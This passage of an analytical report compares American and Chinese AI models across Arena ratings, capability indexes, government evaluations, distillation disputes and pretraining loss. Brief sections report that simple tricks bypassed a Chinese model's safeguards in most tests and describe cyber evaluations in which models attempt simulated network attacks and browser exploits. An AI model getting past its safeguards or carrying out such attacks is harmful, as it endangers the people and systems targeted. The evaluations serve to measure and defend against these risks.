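For d = 39, Claude would win about 55.6% of votes against Dola-Seed, excluding ties.

The 2.7% has no such meaning, because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the two models would be rated 2,503 and 2,464. Claude would still win 55.6% of the votes, but its lead would shrink to 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 instead, the lead would grow to 8.4%. The table shows some of Stanford HAI's other Arena gaps as shares of the vote.

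| Leader and follower | Date | Gap in points | Leader's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B (best closed and open models) | May 2023 | 174 | 73.1% |
| OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 (best American and Chinese) | February 2025 | 5 | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (best American and Chinese) | March 2026 | 39 | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 (best closed and open) | March 2026 | 49 | 57.0% |

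The 39-point difference that Stanford HAI cites as evidence of a closed gap is consistent with Chinese models trailing by about five months. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, American developers needed a little over five months to gain 39 points. This estimate is rough because ratings rise in jumps and Arena's users change what they ask.

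Votes also reflect both taste and ability. A vote on a wedding speech doesn't show which model is better at finding a flaw in a web browser. Stanford HAI adds that developers may be able to test several private versions of a model on Arena, and that training on Arena conversations improves results on similar tests. A high rating may therefore partly reflect how well a developer has tailored the model to Arena's voters.

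### Epoch's capability scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has one unknown number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

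score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope sets how fast scores rise as models improve. A program then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the recorded scores. This method can compare two models that haven't taken exactly the same tests, and it gives more credit for answering a hard question correctly than an easy one. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

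By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Stanford HAI writes that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025, but it is referring to other rankings. Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of about 154, and the best Chinese models, from Alibaba and Moonshot, scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had already passed that level when it came out in April, so the lag was about eight months.

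These scores are less exact than they look. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max a score of 145.3, with a confidence interval from 139.8 to 153.2, and the top of that range is close to the American frontier. An average over several models and years is more reliable than any single figure.

### Turning a score into months

Moonshot, a Beijing company, announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. From the first test results, scaling01 estimated an ECI score of 155.5. The conversion to months takes three steps:

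1. Find the American frontier models with scores just below and just above. These were GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March.
2. Count the time from each of those dates to 16 July, which gives 5.3 months and 4.4 months.
3. Pick a point between the two. K3's score was much closer to that of GPT-5.3 Codex, so the lag was about 5.3 months.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the index used. The Intelligence Index, published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives more than half its weight to short coding problems and to agentic tasks, in which a model must carry out a series of actions. The Chinese model K3 scored between two American models that were 37 and 49 days old, so it was about a month and a half behind on this index. The analyst considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor guide to general ability. On FrontierMath,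 a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

The uncertainty in K3's score matters just as much. Its 90% interval on the ECI ran from 153.9 to 158.2. By the scores Epoch AI (2026) published in May, American models first reached the bottom of that range in December 2025 and the top in April 2026. K3 could therefore have trailed by anywhere from under three months to seven months, even if the American scores were exactly right.

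Another method is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This smooths out the jumps but can also hide a real change, because one very good model barely moves the line. The method gave lags of 6.1 months on the ECI and 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

All of these lags measure how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. That can differ from how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 puts at about 161 on the ECI. The Chinese trend line would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, even though K3 was only about five months behind by the backward-looking measure.

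### What CAISI found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI evaluator, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own report had compared V4 Pro to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each question, but no slope, and it weights five fields equally: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table includes six of CAISI's nine tests.

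| Test | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |

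On the first three tests V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5, and on the last three it is more than 30 points behind. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 overall and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. These scores are scaled like Elo ratings, so a 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 14. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

The mathematics tests are too easy to separate the models, but that explanation works less well for the two software tests. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so developers can tune a model to it and its answers can leak into training data. CAISI's own test, PortBench, is secret and requires a model to rewrite a program in another language. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open-weight models roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Most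 of the recent leading open-weight models are Chinese. American developers can tune their models to public tests too, so the pattern suggests that developers of open-weight models do it more or gain more from it.

Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular online discussion in which commenters called CAISI's evaluation "a hit piece" and objected to its secret benchmarks. That objection is fair for PortBench, which outsiders can't check. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and V4 Pro also did badly on ARC-AGI-2, which an independent foundation runs, and on the hacking test, which is public.

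In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a smaller lag for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. The model performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and about as well at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released a little over four months before it. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

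Small choices in the test set-up also affect the results. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower. An evaluator that used its own standard prompt for every model would have found a larger gap, even though that method also seems fair.

### Who is doing the measuring

CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in how American and Chinese models compare. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* connects CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, to the Trump administration's AI plan, which aims to secure American leadership. According to NIST (2025), the institute to which CAISI belongs, the testers also counted how often models repeated misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party. That count may matter to a buyer, but it doesn't measure capability.

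Chinese companies have an incentive to make the gap look small. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agentic work and none tested hacking. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. These results are good evidence that K3 was strong at coding, but a different set of benchmarks could have produced a different ranking.

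American companies can gain from making Chinese models look close behind. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that Z.ai's next model could build complete hacking tools without human help, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of tests. Anthropic sells competing models and wants tighter chip controls, so a Chinese model that looks both close behind and unsafe helps its case. The finding that the model is strong is more credible because CAISI, a US agency with a different interest, also rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking.

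### The gap in hacking

Governments have tested Chinese models most closely on hacking. The UK AI Security Institute measures the lag by comparing each open-weight model with earlier closed models that performed similarly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

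The two ends of that range come from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. UK AISI also did little to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which probably makes the lag look slightly too long.

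Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so these results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them.

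*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch AI in October 2026, compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on a version of the ECI that includes only hacking benchmarks. The lag it found is near the top of UK AISI's July range, but that doesn't show that the gap had grown, because the two groups used different tests. The American frontier had also just moved quickly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen.

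### American models that nobody outside can use

Nearly all these lags are counted from a model's release date, but companies finish models earlier. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced it on 7 April for selected partners, and released Fable 5, which has about the same ECI score, to the public on 9 June. If a Chinese model matched Fable 5, its lag would therefore be three and a half months longer when counted from the date Anthropic's staff got access than from the public release.

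In an earlier case, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Counting from the announcement would lengthen the Chinese lag at the end of 2025 from about eight months to a full year.

Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so only the difference between the two countries' release delays should be added to the lag. American developers probably wait longer, partly because they do more safety testing, and scaling01 thinks this could add another month. Release dates are the right measure for a hospital choosing a chatbot. In a race to automate AI research, the models available to a company's own researchers matter more, but outsiders cannot measure the gap between the two countries' internal models well.

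### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 as evidence

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's K3 each convinced many people that China had caught up. The strongest evidence for R1 was its Arena rating in February 2025, five points below o1's. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index and finds that R1 was 130 days behind at its release. It matched o1-preview of September 2024, OpenAI's first model trained to reason step by step. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* goes further, arguing that on its set of tasks no open-weight model had caught up with OpenAI's advance even 11 months later.

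R1 was still impressive, because DeepSeek had reproduced a new kind of model quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, 9.8 months behind. R1, a reasoning model that came a month later, was about four months behind. The two figures come from different indexes, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

K3 had a similar reception. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Until then, American officials and executives had relied on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that analysts were now talking of a gap of "weeks".

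A week after the announcement, the British and American government testers published results showing that K3 was well below the best American models in hacking. K3 was at the frontier in web design but months behind it in mathematics. In its headline, Axios generalised from the tasks K3 did best.

### China and open weights are separate comparisons

Many of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, but news reports often present them as comparisons of China with the United States. The two comparisons used to be quite different, because in 2023 and 2024 the best open-weight models often came from America's Meta or France's Mistral. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed closed models by only 71 days when it was released in July 2024.

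In October 2025 Epoch AI put open-weight models an average of three months behind the frontier on its scale. A few months later, it put Chinese models an average of seven months behind on the same scale. The averages differ partly because the first could include American and French models, and the second goes back to a time when Chinese developers were much further behind.

By 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so comparing open-weight models with closed ones had become similar to comparing Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026. Tom's Hardware's later report on a Mozilla study, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives the same figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA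 furniture.

But China also has closed models. One of them, Dola-Seed, was the best Chinese model on Arena in March 2026, scoring ten points higher than the best open-weight one. The best American open model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than the best Chinese open-weight model. This gap isn't evidence that American developers are worse at making models, because the strongest American companies choose not to publish their best weights.

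Policymakers worried about terrorists should look at open-weight models from any country, because anyone can remove their safeguards. If their concern is the Chinese military, they should look at the best Chinese model, open or closed, even if its developer has kept it secret.

### The latest readings

Raschka's estimate for 3 December 2026 is the most recent for the gap in general ability. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time, unlike the company's better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

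Even this simple count depends on which dates are used. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 only because another 29 days passed. Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The lag on that date, which is the better one for comparing countries, was 52 days.

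When the frontier speeds up, a follower's lag in days can also stay short while the gap in ability grows large. On 3 December the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fable 5 had reached Ergo's 323 in June, and 84 days later, in September, Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's 337. If both models scored close to those levels, Anthropic gained about 14 points in that time. At that pace Moonshot would need about six months to get from 337 to 368.

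The gap also widened on the Intelligence Index. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55 points, more than GPT-6 Astra and three fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record ECI score of 174 for Fable 5.2 in November, compared with 166 for Fable 5.1.

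The newest result on hacking is from 8 December. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model matched the American one, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest network UK AISI tried. This match implies a lag of four to five months.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Chinese model | Result |
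|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Hacking version of the ECI (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months behind |
| 23 October | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Willison) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 points behind |
| 3 December | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days behind |
| 4 December | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (EconoTimes) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 to 12 points behind |
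| 8 December | Simulated network attacks (UK AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Level with an American model from June |

A reasonable estimate is therefore that Chinese models trail American ones by three months on the general work that Artificial Analysis tests and by four to seven months on hacking. Both figures are for released models. Private tests like CAISI's have tended to show longer lags. CAISI's most recent overall comparison, from July, put GLM-5.2 six months behind.

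## Whether a lead would last

Chinese models trail American ones by a few months, so the case for being first depends on whether the leader could keep or widen that gap long enough to use it. Arbel and Tokson point out that a few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. These technologies depend on factories, heavy investment and skills that engineers learn on the job, so they are much harder to copy than a better way to train a model.

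### How followers catch up

Developers can learn a lot from what others publish. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Patel and Han (2026) measured the value of such public knowledge in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7, and newer data cut it by a factor of 12. If the two gains multiply, someone using only public knowledge in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computing power needed in 2019 for the same result. The models were far smaller than frontier models, so the reductions may differ at larger scale.

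American companies now publish less, but competitors can also learn from their products. OpenAI said little about how it had built its first reasoning model, o1, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. Competitors can learn more from models with open weights. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had trained R1.

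Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some people steal it. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Arbel and Tokson think private companies' networked data centres are easier targets than classified government sites. A rival that stole a model's weights would match that model at once, whereas a published paper would save it only part of the work. Outsiders can't tell how often such thefts succeed.

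### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers, then use those grades as rewards in training.

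In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month.

The US government followed on 8 September with a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said the companies got round regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". They called distillation the "core" of the companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement".

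China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. Associated Press (2026) reported that the ministry said distillation "is a common practice", accused the United States of "double standards" and of seeking a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies also distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the campaign as an extension of older American complaints about stolen intellectual property and predicts that it will lead to controls on models and algorithms.

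The ministry answers only part of the accusation. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to how the companies got access and to their breach of the developers' terms of use. Other companies' use of distillation has no bearing on whether these six used fake accounts. The charge of double standards is stronger when American developers complain about copying, since they trained their own models on other people's writing from the internet.

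The advisory is weaker on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1. It could have helped train only later versions, not the original R1 that shocked investors in January 2025. Older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have helped train the original.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But when Moonshot announced K3, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only three days in June and about two weeks in July. MindStudio's *Kimi K3 distillation controversy* cites researchers who say that about two weeks is too short to collect the data and train a new large model on it. Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers to improve a model it had nearly finished.

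Others doubt that copying alone could produce a model as good as K3. OpenAI is one of the companies complaining about distillation, but Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said that distillation could not explain K3's performance, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the view that Chinese developers advance simply by copying. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that distillation helps less as a model nears the frontier, where more of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding.

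Anthropic's count of exchanges with Claude also suggests that copying more does not by itself produce a better model. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, but the models that convinced people China had caught up came from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which accounted for the rest. The count covers only Claude, and only until February.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits the evidence better because developers pretrain large models on trillions of tokens. Billions of distilled tokens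 can't replace that stage, though they can save a lot of work in later stages.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they copy American models through distillation. That would be true of a company that did nothing else. But if copying works well, American companies can't get far ahead either while they sell access to their best models.

Blocking distillation is difficult. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that American companies' defences have had mixed success, because measures that stop misuse also make products harder to use. When Anthropic bans accounts, others replace them within hours. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but customers wrongly suspected could also get worse answers.

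### What could make a lead last

The United States' main lasting advantage is computing power; it hosts about seven times as much as China. Some training methods work better at larger scale, so a leaked method can bring a larger gain to the side with more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. If the benefit grows steadily between those points, a developer with seven times its rival's computing power gains only about a quarter more from the method. This helps the leader, but much less than keeping the method secret would.

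Arbel and Tokson argue that OpenAI's o1 made chips less important by moving the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate. But chips still seem to matter a good deal, because Moonshot appears to have brought Kimi K3 closer to the frontier partly by using more computing power for each task. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that an average task costs $0.94 on K3 and $1.04 on GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas earlier Chinese open-weight models were far cheaper.

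A company can also keep its best model to itself. Competitors then can't distil it, and they may not learn that a new method works. But the company gives up the model's revenue and still has to guard the weights. Slowing down also carries a risk of theft. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that if companies stop training stronger models but keep discovering better methods, the unused methods accumulate, and a rival can steal them and advance quickly.

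The most important possibility is that AI speeds up AI research, because the leader would then have better researchers as well as better products. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in METR's *Notes* that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. After a METR investigation inside Anthropic, Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) concluded that AI had probably already doubled the company's pace of progress. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) also estimates a speed-up of about two times, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit it later.

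The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in 2026. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did, with AI researchers playing little part.

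If the lead comes from a training method, it could shrink as the method spreads to Chinese developers, as it spread from one American company to another. If it comes from automated research, it is more likely to last, because such research favours whoever has the best models and the most chips to run them on. But rivals can still gain some of that advantage while companies sell the tools. According to the American agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to develop its own software.

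### OpenAI's pretraining data

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a record of how well the company's models had done in pretraining since GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed that developers use this measure of pretraining performance to set shared safety limits, and acknowledged that it would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives every possible next word a probability. If it gives "chocolate" 40%, its loss on that word is −ln(0.40), or about 0.92. The model's loss is the average over a whole test text.

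OpenAI tested the models on its own computer code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At those losses, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

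*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the results of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The calculation excludes an unreleased internal model.

The ratio is high partly because earlier progress was slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied two years of saved-up research and spare computing power in a few months. If so, the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up both. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way progress was measured partly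 explains the shape of the curve, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

These data include no Chinese models, so they do not measure the gap between the United States and China. If a Chinese developer published its own loss, the figure would not be directly comparable, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues think an outside group could fairly easily build a shared test for all the leading companies.

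Even a shared test would leave out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as they appear to be, the difference is more than twice the gap between the best American and Chinese models in December 2025. A country could therefore match its rival in pretraining but be far behind overall, or the reverse.

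OpenAI's data show that pretraining at one leading American company improved much faster in 2026 than before. When the leader improves faster, a lag of the same number of months represents a larger gap in capability.

### Constant lag, growing gap

If the leader gains 12 points a year on some capability scale and the follower reaches each level seven months later, the gap is the yearly gain times the lag in years, or 12 × 7/12 = 7 points. If the leader's progress doubles to 24 points a year and the lag stays at seven months, the gap grows to 14 points.

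| Months after the speed-up | Leader | Follower | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 93 | 7 months | 7 points |
| 3 | 106 | 96 | 7 months | 10 points |
| 7 | 114 | 100 | 7 months | 14 points |
| 12 | 124 | 110 | 7 months | 14 points |

If AI progress doubles in speed and the follower stays the same number of days behind, the capability gap doubles. A speed-up of this size is realistic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, and no change in pace on the fourth.

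But the follower's lag may change. If distillation let the follower stay 7 points behind, the lag would halve to three and a half months. If it lacked the chips to speed up at all, both the lag and the gap would keep growing. Policymakers could miss a widening gap if they track only the number of months, or miss how soon the follower will reach the leader's current level if they track only the points.

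### How large a gap would be decisive?

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the technology writer Dan Wang, who doubts that any AI lead would be decisive. Wang thinks Chinese developers are close enough to follow the Americans to superintelligence. Unless the advantage were immediately decisive, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

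Roggeveen thinks the nuclear comparison supports both sides. Who got the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had been first. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered as much in the Cold War. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use those four years to stop the Soviet programme. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends partly on what the leading country is willing to do with it.

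People who expect very fast progress reply that the four-year American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is a poor guide. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". At ten times the normal pace, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress, which is longer than the monopoly lasted. Cotra calculates, by simple extrapolation, that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the recent acceleration compounds. A country seven months ahead could then have superintelligence while its rival did not.

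This reply is strongest for things that AI can do without building anything, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Someone still has to build missile defences and drone fleets, and sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite argue that procurement and production would slow down even brilliant ideas. The leader would have only seven calendar months to build them, however many years' worth of research its AI did in that time. Even a leader that relied on hacking instead could not easily disable many of China's nuclear systems because, as Arbel and Tokson note, they are not connected to networks.

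## Whether China is racing for the same goal

People who want the United States to reach superintelligence first usually assume that China is trying to get there too. If it is, an American slowdown could give China the lead. If China mainly wants AI in its factories, phones and hospitals, the United States would lose less by slowing down, and talk of a race might push Beijing into one. The evidence differs for China's government, companies and military.

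### The government's plans

China's main policy on the use of AI is "AI Plus", which the State Council (2025) released on 26 August 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists its three goals:

- By 2027, over 70% adoption of new AI applications such as smart devices and agents.
- By 2030, over 90% adoption.
- By 2035, an "intelligent economy and society".

These targets are for using AI, and they are loosely defined. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts as a smart device, China could reach 70% while far fewer people use AI for anything important. Microsoft estimated that only 16.4% of working-age people in China used generative AI in early 2026.

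The State Council also wants research into several approaches to AI. This suggests it does not want to rely only on ever larger language models, the approach behind most American forecasts of AGI. Under the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a related industrial policy translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), officials are to select 1,000 companies as models for others and build a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

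The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, gives more support to the view that China wants AGI, though the term alone doesn't show that Beijing means what American companies mean by it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which may be no more than a model that handles many kinds of task. The Communist Party's Politburo had already used the term in April 2023, when it told officials to take the development of such AI seriously and guard against the risks.

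The plan also calls for better AI chips, new model architectures and work on core algorithms, according to AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026). A country trying to build AGI would want all three, but so would one that wanted cheaper factory software without depending on Nvidia. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the plan is China's first since the United States and its partners restricted chip sales. The plan's science strategy places AI alongside quantum computing, biotechnology and energy.

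The Chinese government does use competitive language. In a machine translation of the draft plan that Wallstreetcn (2026) published, it wants to "seize the commanding heights of artificial intelligence industry applications", but the contest there is over applications. None of these accounts of the plan describes a deadline or a budget for AGI, or anything like the Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed to Congress.

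### What Chinese leaders tell other countries

Chinese leaders usually reject the idea of a race when they speak to foreigners. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that a fair relationship meant rejecting a "zero-sum game" and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This is almost the opposite of the Biden administration's aim of keeping as large a lead as possible. But Wang was describing relations in general, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the country ahead not to seek an advantage.

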